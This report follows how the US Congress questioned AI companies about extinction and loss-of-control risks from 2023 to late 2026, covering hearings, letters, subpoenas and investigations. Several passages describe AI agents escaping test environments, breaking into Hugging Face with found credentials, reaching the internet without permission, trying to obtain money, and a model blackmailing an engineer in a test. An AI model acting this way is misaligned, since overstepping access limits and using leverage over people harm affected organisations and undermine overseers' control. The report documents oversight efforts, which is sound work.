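One of the most famous examples of corporate testimony to Congress was voluntary. On April 14, 1994, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified at the invitation of Representative Henry Waxman's health subcommittee. Under oath, each said he believed that nicotine was not addictive. Leaked company documents soon undermined their testimony. The Justice Department investigated the executives for possible perjury but never charged them. Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009.

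Lying about a belief is hard to prove. An AI executive who gave a probability of extinction under oath would be in much the same position as the tobacco executives, because nobody could show that the number was false. Questions about particular test results or internal warnings would be more useful, since a committee could check the answers against company records.

On October 1, 2020, the Senate Commerce Committee voted unanimously to authorize subpoenas for Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jack Dorsey of Twitter. Its ranking member, Maria Cantwell, had opposed the subpoenas until the committee widened the subject of the hearing. The three men agreed to appear before the committee issued any subpoenas, and testified by video on October 28, six days before the presidential election. Republicans complained that the platforms removed too many posts, and Democrats that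 they left up too much false information. Congress ended its term without changing the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

The Senate Judiciary Committee had to subpoena the heads of Discord, Snap and X for its January 31, 2024 hearing on online child sexual exploitation. Discord and X refused to accept the subpoenas on their executives' behalf, so the committee enlisted the US Marshals. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and TikTok's Shou Zi Chew agreed to come without subpoenas. The hearing took place about ten weeks after the committee announced the subpoenas, and Zuckerberg apologized there to families in the audience. In July the Senate passed a child safety bill by 91 votes to 3, though the hearing was only partly responsible because senators had been working on the bill for years. The House never voted on it before that Congress ended.

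Huang's interview on December 1, 2026, was under oath, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). It lasted nearly 12 hours, and the transcript is 253 pages long. Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times, or about once every five minutes (NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026)). A committee can compel witnesses to attend, but it can't do much when they say they don't remember unless it already has the documents.

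### Has Congress subpoenaed the head of an AI laboratory?

In the clearest case, which was unrelated to extinction, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of House Judiciary, subpoenaed Sam Altman of OpenAI on November 5, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports that Jordan was worried about foreign regulations limiting what Americans can say online. MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025) reports that he wanted OpenAI's communications with foreign governments, so the subpoena was for records rather than Altman's testimony.

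Other approaches to Altman were requests. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him about potential conflicts of interest. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Republican chair and Democratic ranking member of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked him for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Senator Hawley also wrote to OpenAI, and Representative Casar led a letter that his office called a "demand" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026).

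Casar also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but that decision was up to Republicans (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Several Republican chairs in the House could have issued subpoenas without anyone's permission, so the lack of any known subpoena over safety reflects their choices more than a gap in the law.

The Congressional Research Service notes that no complete count of subpoenas exists, because committees don't have to announce them. A committee could have sent one quietly, but that seems unlikely for a famous executive and a subject in the headlines, since the chair would probably want voters to know.

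Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate. The latest entries, from just before Thanksgiving, are mostly about Nvidia's compliance with export controls and the Trump administration's part in Huang's return as chief executive.

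## What did lawmakers ask about extinction from 2023 to early 2026?

Members of Congress raised extinction or loss of control in most of the major AI sessions between May 2023 and April 2026. Usually only a few members did so, and they seldom pressed for a direct answer. The sessions focused mainly on safety in 2023 and on competition with China in 2025, but some of the earlier worry about safety had returned by April 2026. Nobody seems to have published a count of such questions across all AI hearings, so the evidence comes from individual sessions.

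### Sam Altman, May 2023

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard sworn testimony from Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired professor known for criticizing the AI industry's claims. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was the ranking member.

*Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, records that Blumenthal quoted Altman's description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which the senator called his own biggest nightmare. In response, Altman said he expected better jobs to replace those that AI would eliminate, and he described GPT-4, his company's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature".

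Marcus pointed out that Altman had avoided the question, and said he doubted that employment was Altman's worst fear. He thought the senators should find out what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He didn't mention extinction, and Blumenthal moved on. Two weeks later, Altman signed the public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

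John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, deliberately or not, "to kill all of us". He asked each of them for two or three specific reforms. Montgomery suggested disclosure rules and limits on the riskiest uses. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs before any widespread release, and an agency that could recall products.

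Altman's answer dealt most directly with loss of control. He proposed a licensing agency for the most capable systems, independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Kennedy asked for more details in writing, then asked how much money Altman made.

Senators of both parties liked the idea of licensing. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, wanted an agency that could take away a company's license, and both Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery opposed a new agency. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that licensing could cover such a broad technology. Altman replied that licensing was for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Much of the remaining discussion covered false election information, songwriters'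 rights and the survival of local news.

### Bengio, Russell and Amodei, July 2023

Blumenthal's subcommittee discussed extinction much more directly on July 25, 2023, with Bengio, Russell and Amodei. Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut kept calling AI "scary" and that the image of an out-of-control machine held their attention, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He mentioned extinction himself and called for a regulator that would also fund research on countermeasures against runaway systems.

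Each witness emphasized a different danger. In his written testimony, Amodei listed threats to humanity from autonomous AI among the long-term risks, but he used his opening remarks to warn about biological weapons. He thought AI might give many would-be attackers the knowledge they lacked within two to three years. Bengio was more worried about humans losing control of superhuman systems, which he thought could arrive within a few years or a few decades. He wanted developers to be licensed and several countries to jointly run secure laboratories that would work on defenses against "rogue" AI.

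Russell said the basic problem was how to keep power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves. He proposed a kill switch that developers would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He also proposed that the government force companies to withdraw systems that broke safety rules. A company that couldn't show how it would prevent another violation might go out of business, so it would have a strong reason to understand its own models.

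Blumenthal asked first about the 2024 election, but returned to superhuman AI in a second round of questions. He described a system that might decide on its own to create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply, and asked whether effective countermeasures were possible. Amodei said better ways of measuring the danger had to come first, and that he was "worried about our ability to do this in time". Bengio's personal guess was that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely, but he said some risk would remain because bad actors would ignore the rules.

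Blumenthal also asked about "safety brakes" for AI systems that spread like viruses. Amodei supported them because he thought a dangerous model would probably pass testing at least once. All three witnesses favored requiring companies to report serious failures.

Hawley had other priorities, and asked Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, chips from Taiwan, and poorly paid workers in Kenya who had screened disturbing text for OpenAI. His idea of a dystopia was one, two or three corporations controlling AI. The Press Herald reported that some AI researchers rejected the witnesses' short timelines, and that skeptics suspected such claims were marketing. Nobody on the panel made these arguments.

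The subcommittee met again on September 12 to hear from William Dally of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, according to Miller's *Transcript* (2023). IAPP's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation* reports that Blumenthal and Hawley had by then agreed on principles for a bill, including licenses for companies developing high-risk AI and an independent oversight body. Blumenthal in particular had adopted much of what the witnesses proposed.

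### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. In the fall of 2023, he and three other senators, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine private "Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. The eighth, on December 6, was about "doomsday scenarios".

In his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen or become more capable than the smartest humans, and whether other countries would slow down if the United States did. Participants submitted written statements beforehand. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology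 and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called talk of "God-like" AI misleading (*Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023).

Schumer opened the discussion by asking all 17 participants for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their probabilities of a disastrous and a good outcome from AGI. Each had at most 30 seconds to answer. There is no public transcript, but several participants described the exchange to Miller for *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). Bourgon estimated p(doom) at 10% or more but thought the exact number mattered little because any such risk was unacceptably high. Omaar compared AGI doom to other hypothetical disasters, such as physicists accidentally making a black hole.

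Russell refused to give a probability because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. This could well be true, since the guests included investors, but nobody published the individual answers. People with a financial interest don't always deny the danger. Amodei runs an AI company and still considers a catastrophe quite possible.

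The forum left the participants divided. Young wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring different levels of risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Schumer still said in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) that alignment research was key to reducing existential risk and that the federal government had a role in making sure it happened quickly. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists only two senators who attended any part of the forum.

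Later that day, Schumer hosted the final forum, on national security. He mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in about 450 words of opening remarks. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and most of the other industry guests asked for more government money to speed up AI development.

### The 2024 roadmap

People who followed the forums hoped for major legislation in 2024, according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023). On May 15, 2024, the four hosts, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, instead published a roadmap of suggestions for Senate committees. Its introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the reasons for starting the project, but its recommendations don't mention extinction or loss of control. The roadmap also renames the doomsday forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

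Their most specific request was for Congress to raise spending on AI innovation outside defense to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. ABC News later described this as $32 billion over three years, but the roadmap gives it as an annual figure. Some of the additional funding they proposed would go to safety, including the government's AI Safety Institute.

The senators mainly asked for more study of the most extreme risks. They encouraged committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and develop a policy. They also asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. Altman, Marcus and Amodei had recommended such tests to the Senate a year earlier.

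The plan met mostly with disappointment and condemnation (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), although IBM's chief executive praised it. Critics objected to its focus on innovation and its lack of detail, according to *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024).

### Altman returns, May 2025

Altman's next major appearance was before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025. Republicans now controlled the Senate, and Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the committee. The other witnesses were Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. None of the witnesses was an academic or independent safety researcher.

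Cruz presented a choice between America's tradition of "entrepreneurial freedom" and Europe's "command and control policies", according to Brown (2025), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*. All the witnesses urged senators to make AI projects easier to build and finance. Altman wanted "one federal framework that is light touch". In 2023 he had told senators that government should be able to stop a company from operating, and now he was emphasizing speed. This wasn't necessarily a complete reversal, because a single federal framework could still include licenses for the most powerful systems.

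Democrats also talked about the race with China. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said the purpose of the race was to ensure that "American values prevail". Senators from both parties raised cybersecurity, privacy and misleading content. Brown's report mentions no question about extinction, but it is a short news story and could easily have left one out.

### The House China committee, June 2025

A month later, the House select committee on China held a hearing on why American AI must lead. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired it. The witnesses were the defense scholar Thomas Mahnken, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for a group that lobbies on AI.

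Beall told the members that the United States was in two races with China. His written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, described the first as a familiar contest for commercial, military and political advantage, which America should try to win. The second was a race to superintelligence, which he said "cannot be won – only survived", because such a system could be catastrophic whichever country built it. He suggested a limited dialogue with China and possibly a treaty, if each side could verify that the other was complying. This argument gave members who wanted to be tough on China a way to take loss of control seriously too.

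*Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the video of the hearing member by member. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a film clip to illustrate "a rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. He also promoted his bill to require that AGI follow human values and the law. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that would soon do their own research and development.

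Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an Anthropic test in which the company's model, Claude, tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario. Clark answered that publishing such results and testing more models would help. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better."

Lawmakers got less complete answers to their more general questions about superintelligence. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Beall what an international agreement on extreme uses of AI should cover. Beall started with missiles and autonomous weapons and ran out of time just after reaching superintelligence. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised superintelligence at the end of her time and left none for a reply. Clark had already warned that a system comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027.

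Mowshowitz also criticized Clark for reassuring members and emphasizing the race more than the danger. Clark told them that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, and compared safety to seat belts and airbags, which helped carmakers sell more cars. That comparison could persuade members who feared that safety rules would slow American companies, but it doesn't cover a system that would have to be delayed for years to make it safe.

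### The House Oversight roundtable, April 2026

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", with company executives and academics. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened it by praising the industry. Anthropic had recently restricted access to its Mythos model because it was so good at breaking into computer systems, and many members were worried.

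Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that the Office of Rep. Dave Min republished. "I don't think it's going to kill us," said Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked in 2023. But he also wanted the government to fund serious safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models worked. Beall, also on this panel, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not deal with national security concerns.

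Other members asked about sexual deepfakes, military AI that might refuse to use lethal force, and federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would pass sensible rules before "the house is on fire". The roundtable had none of the celebrity of Altman's first hearing.

### Why did the questions change?

Republican control explains part of the shift toward competition. Republicans took over the Senate and the White House in January 2025, so Cruz could choose the Commerce hearing's subject and witnesses. President Trump wanted fewer limits on AI, which gave Republican chairs little reason to call for new ones.

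But the shift began while Democrats ran the Senate. Schumer was already stressing China in December 2023, and the 2024 roadmap was mainly about innovation. Republicans such as Kennedy in 2023, Dunn and Moran in 2025, and Crane in 2026 also asked some of the most direct questions about losing control of AI.

Some of the apparent change between 2023 and 2025 also comes from comparing committees with different interests. A committee on China will naturally discuss China, while Blumenthal was unusually interested in AI safety as chair of his subcommittee. His subcommittee held another hearing in September 2024, at which former OpenAI insiders warned about AGI.

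Industry influence is harder to judge. Two of the three witnesses in July 2023 were professors, while all four in May 2025 were company executives who wanted fewer obstacles. But executives also testified in 2023, when Altman asked for licensing. The hearings alone can't show whether companies changed what they asked for because senators had become less interested in regulation, or senators lost interest partly because of the companies.

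The timing of lawmakers' questions fits news events better than it fits public concern about extinction, which had fallen by late 2024. The 2023 hearings followed the release of ChatGPT and open letters about the dangers of AI. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled leading American ones, which Beall called a wake-up call. Dunn's questions in June followed Anthropic's blackmail test, and the 2026 roundtable followed the announcement about Mythos.

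Members seem to ask about whatever has recently alarmed them, within the topics the chair has chosen. That would explain why concern about losing control of AI returned in 2026 without any change of party. Six sessions are too few to distinguish this explanation from the others with much confidence.

### What do hearings achieve?

Members of Congress sometimes use hearings mainly to perform for voters. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park studied this in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), using transcripts of 12,820 House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016. Park had people judge how far members were sending a political message rather than seeking information in a sample of statements, then trained a program to score the rest. Members with little power over legislation tended to grandstand more, including minority-party members when the other party controlled both Congress and the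 presidency.

Krishnamoorthi was in that position in June 2025, and a film clip about a robot uprising fits the description. In *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023), Park found that members who grandstanded more went on to win a larger share of the vote. A member may therefore gain from a dramatic question about extinction even if the witness has no time to answer, though the question can also be sincere. Park's data end before any of these AI hearings and don't include the Senate, so they can't be used to measure how much of the questioning was grandstanding.

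By the end of July 2023, senators had heard detailed proposals at hearings for licenses, independent audits, tests for self-copying, incident reports and forced recalls. Russell had named breaking into other computers as a reason to shut a system down. Congress had not required such shutdowns by law when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly three years later.

The same few people provided much of this information. Bengio and Russell appeared in both July and December 2023, and Beall in both 2025 and 2026. Inviting them again helped members who had missed the earlier sessions, but Congress kept hearing similar warnings. A committee that wanted to test those warnings would have learned more by questioning these people alongside their strongest critics, as Schumer did in private.

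Senators could quote Altman's on-the-record support for licensing in 2023 against him if he later opposed it. But the statement did not oblige him to keep supporting licensing, and OpenAI could still release models without a license. In July 2023, Hawley complained that the Senate talked a great deal about big technology companies but did "absolutely zero" to bring meaningful bills to a vote.

The forums may also have delayed legislation. Schumer announced his plan in June 2023, and the roadmap came out 11 months later, leaving committees less than eight months before the end of that Congress to write and pass bills. Some of that time was well spent, since many senators knew little about AI. A faster process might have failed anyway, because Republicans controlled the House and could block most bills in the Senate. But the senators spent much of the period when interest was highest preparing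 advice for committees that could have begun drafting in 2023.

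## What did Congress do after the incidents and warnings of 2026?

Between July and early December 2026, members of Congress sent AI companies dozens of questions, opened a Senate investigation and held a handful of hearings. As far as is publicly known, no head of a leading AI laboratory testified at the hearings. Most of the demands came from Democrats, who were in the minority and couldn't enforce them. The companies mainly responded by pointing to reports they had already published.

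### Meetings and letters in July and August

Congress first responded in private. In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia arranged to meet Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, could not have forced either man to come. His spokesperson would not disclose the agenda, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) reported on July 30 that Altman had talked with lawmakers about the breach and future oversight.

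Two more companies soon reported incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had reached the internet in three cases and gained access to real organizations' systems. On August 5, Meta said that one of its models had breached another company. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used the same testing contractor, Irregular. Irregular blamed the Anthropic and Meta incidents on a misconfigured test environment rather than an escape. No regulator had caught any of the incidents, so Congress depended on the companies to disclose them and provide the details.

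On August 3, leaders of a House cybersecurity panel asked Altman for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*, 2026). A week later, The Next Web counted no other formal request backed by a committee. It isn't publicly known whether Altman gave the briefing.

The largest batch of demands came on August 10, when Greg Casar of Texas, Delia Ramirez of Illinois and 17 other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They wanted the executives to answer questions under oath and independent experts to testify too. They warned that Congress had to act before such an incident "leads to a much larger catastrophe", MeriTalk reported.

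Only Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could grant the request. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting productive and described plans for a "light touch" framework. His spokesman did not respond to MeriTalk's questions about the letter, and no hearing with the two executives is known to have followed.

Casar also led letters to the companies themselves. Twenty-nine members signed the one to OpenAI, which contained 23 questions and set a deadline of August 24. Some questions were about basic facts, such as when testing began and when OpenAI could have stopped the incident. Others dealt directly with loss of control:

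- How many times in the past year had a model inside the company taken unauthorized action outside its limits?
- Had any model left instructions that could help future versions escape OpenAI's constraints?
- Would OpenAI commit to safeguards before pursuing recursively self-improving AI?
- What did OpenAI still not know about the incident?

The letter to Anthropic had 22 signatures according to The Next Web and 23 according to MeriTalk. The lawmakers asked why the company's contractor had failed to notice the incidents and what the models had been trying to do. They also wanted details of Claude's failed attempt to obtain real money.

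Investigators could have checked many of the answers against computer logs, but the lawmakers complained that neither company had released the logs. The lawmakers could not compel an answer, and MeriTalk found a few days later that neither chief executive had publicly responded. On August 26, two days after the deadline, OpenAI published a detailed account of the breach that covered some of the same subjects. Neither company seems to have published a reply to the individual questions.

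Bernie Sanders also wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg on August 10, telling them to pause AI development and citing their published safety commitments. By September, OpenAI had paused one type of training on its most advanced models while it improved security. That was much less than Sanders wanted, and there is no sign that the letter caused it.

### Hawley's investigation

The August letters show that lawmakers were worried about loss of control before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. His warning gave them a reason to talk openly about extinction. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI within two days. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) quotes his plan to examine the hack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk" of new AI products.

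Hawley had more power than the Democrats who had written in August. He chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management, so he could hold a hearing without asking his party's leaders. He gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over internal communications, technical information and company policies. He also asked who would be liable "when AI goes rogue".

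According to Axios, Hawley wrote in the letter that three Anthropic researchers had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Kapko attributes that number only to Evan Hubinger, so Hawley may have presented one researcher's estimate as a shared finding.

Hawley had a firmer basis for his criticism that OpenAI was "reckless" to continue testing after staff had noticed AI agents misbehaving. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, compares this charge with OpenAI's own timeline. In late May, a team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and accessing the internet without permission. The company rebuilt the affected service and resumed cybersecurity tests in July, and the agents quickly set up the message board again. They found and used Hugging Face credentials between July 10 and 12, but OpenAI's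 security staff did not notice unusual activity until July 19.

OpenAI says people did not understand the implications in May. If that is true, the company missed a warning rather than knowingly ignoring one. Hawley's demand for documents was important because internal messages could help show whether it is true. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted key details from its report and given outside investigators too little information.

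In a letter on September 10, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to immediately give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. Agency specialists could probably have made better use of technical records than senators could. But the company was free to refuse a request from a member of the minority.

OpenAI gave one response to both senators. ABC News quotes a spokesperson who called the breach an important moment for AI safety and said the company had already investigated it and published a detailed report. The quoted statement doesn't mention access for federal agencies or the documents Hawley wanted.

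### A briefing and a letter about the recess

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, joined the calls for action on September 13. ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to slow AI development and noted that AI chief executives had recently acknowledged the need to do so. House Democrats discussed AI privately two days later.

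Sanders planned an hour-long private briefing on September 16 for senators of both parties. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

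The briefing left out the companies, so executives couldn't dominate the discussion as they sometimes had at earlier Senate events. Cotra could also describe an actual incident, which many senators would find easier to judge than a forecast. But Hinton and Tegmark are prominent advocates of caution, and the list included no prominent skeptic. It is unclear how many senators attended or whether the briefing changed anyone's mind.

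On the same day, 107 House Democrats, about half of the total, asked Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johnson indicated within hours that the recess would go ahead. Four members of the House AI Caucus told reporters that voluntary self-audits by developers were not enough.

Only 19 members had signed the August letter asking Johnson for hearings. The increase suggests that Coxon's warning made the subject more urgent for Democrats, but the two letters aren't fully comparable because the election was much nearer by September, and accusing Republicans of taking a vacation during a crisis was good campaign material.

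### Did a hearing follow?

Hawley held a hearing called "Rogue AI" on September 30. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Altman declined Hawley's invitation to appear. The chair of the full committee could have subpoenaed him after giving notice, but there is no known subpoena.

The hearing took place a day before OpenAI's answers were due, so senators may not have had them when questioning witnesses. It isn't publicly known whether the company met the deadline or what documents it provided.

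Witnesses described how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing laws might offer some ways to hold companies responsible. Senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would let China take the lead.

Liability could give companies a strong reason to prevent break-ins, since the victims can sue and a court can estimate their losses. It would be much less useful against extinction, which would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. It might also be too weak to deter a company from risking a very large but survivable disaster, because the company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

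A lawsuit might also produce information that Congress had failed to obtain. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the breach. The group wants a court order barring the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". If the case survives early challenges, the group's lawyers could demand documents and question employees under oath.

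After the election, the House held hearings on AI, but mostly not about the incidents and warnings. On December 1 a House Science subcommittee examined how AI was improving lives and advancing discovery. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists four witnesses, none of whom ran an AI laboratory. They included the mathematician Terence Tao and the co-founder of a biotechnology company.

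Around the same time, another House subcommittee held a hearing on AI. Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, used it to ask about President Trump's involvement with Nvidia and to call for stronger federal oversight of AI and more protection for workers and communities, by her account in *Brown in AI Hearing* (2026).

A House Homeland Security subcommittee planned a December 10 hearing on the country's readiness for a major incident involving advanced AI, a subject closer to the September warnings. The witnesses listed in the Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* include security specialists and a researcher from the AI Now Institute, but again nobody from a leading AI laboratory.

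### A special session or a select committee

Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress the day after Coxon's post. The Constitution lets the president convene Congress on extraordinary occasions, and congressional leaders can call members back from a recess. Neither Trump nor Johnson wanted to call members back. Members would also have returned without a bill that enough of them supported.

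Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a more practical idea in September, a bipartisan select committee on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had privately suggested something similar to House Democratic leaders. Solender reported that Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue it. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance of success.

The main objection was that the new panel would clash with existing committees. Commerce committees oversee much of the industry, Judiciary committees deal with liability, and Homeland Security committees handle cyberattacks. Their chairs could lose staff, publicity and perhaps control of important bills. The objection is likely to be strongest in January 2027, when Democratic chairs take over and want to use their new powers.

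But dividing the subject among committees also has drawbacks. The Senate's most direct examination of rogue AI took place in a subcommittee that also covers the District of Columbia and the census. Each committee has to learn the technical details separately, and companies may face overlapping requests. One senior Democrat told Solender that a select committee would spare other committees' staff from learning about AI in depth.

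Congress could reduce the conflict by letting the new panel investigate and recommend policies while existing committees kept control of legislation. The House select committee on China works this way. The panel would still need subpoena power to do much more than hold public discussions, and its members would have to persuade the chairs of those committees to act on their findings.

In November, the Center for American Progress argued for a joint committee of House and Senate members in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The think tank is mainly concerned about AI that automates AI research, a problem it considers urgent enough to need decisive action. A joint committee could keep the House and Senate from duplicating work, but both chambers would have to agree to create it.

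### Why did Republican leaders hold back?

Congress didn't pass a major bill in September partly because it had little time. When the warnings came that month, the House had only four working days left before the election, far too few to write a careful law on a new subject. But lack of time doesn't explain why leaders refused to change the schedule, which they controlled, or why they didn't call AI executives to testify after the election.

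Republican leaders also had little reason to challenge the president. Trump called the idea that AI threatens humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*). Pushing for strict rules would have started a fight within the party weeks before an election, over a bill Trump could veto.

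Some Republicans interpreted the president's position less strictly. Jay Obernolte of California, who led the House AI task force, thought Trump was objecting to excessive regulation rather than all oversight. Obernolte wanted Congress to act soon and feared a "Chernobyl moment" that would hurt people. He also chaired the subcommittee that held the December hearing on AI's benefits.

House Republicans did not always defer to Trump. In November, Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive after Trump pushed its board to do so. Hendrix and Jackson record that three Republican House chairs responded that the reinstatement did not erase the national security questions. House Republicans still interviewed Huang on December 1. They could confront an executive whom the president supported when the issue was exports to China, on which they already agreed, but they had no similar agreement about the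 threat of extinction from AI.

Johnson also seemed to see the companies as partners. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that on September 13 he played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with them. He had earlier said Congress should establish safeguards without burying the market in red tape.

Other Republicans opposed quick action because they distrusted the same companies. Troy Downing of Montana thought there was "a false sense of urgency" and suspected that executives had another motive for requesting government action, since they could slow their own work. Brad Knott of North Carolina worried that big companies wanted rules to suppress smaller competitors. Like Johnson, these members did not want to write the strict rules that some executives were requesting.

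The companies didn't agree on those rules either. Gold and Wu found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry regulate itself. Even a Republican leader who wanted to act would have had to choose between competing proposals with little time to study them.

### The skeptics' case

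Downing's objection resembles Steven Sinofsky's complaint that the companies could just stop. Insiders answer that less careful competitors would continue, but that doesn't excuse every choice to move quickly. Congress could test the companies' sincerity by asking which projects they had delayed for safety and what the delays had cost.

Knott raises the common concern that regulation would protect large AI companies from smaller competitors. That would depend on how Congress wrote the rules. Requirements that applied only to the few companies training the most powerful systems would put little burden on a small business.

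Other Republicans doubted that Congress knew enough about AI. Ralph Norman of South Carolina called it "too complex a subject" to rush before the end of the year. Jimmy Patronis of Florida wanted oversight and a kill switch but doubted that lawmakers could tell a new industry what to do. He suggested repealing the law that protects internet companies from liability for other people's content, but repeal would do little about an AI system that hacks a company on its own. Lack of knowledge is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules but a weaker reason to avoid hearings, where members can learn.

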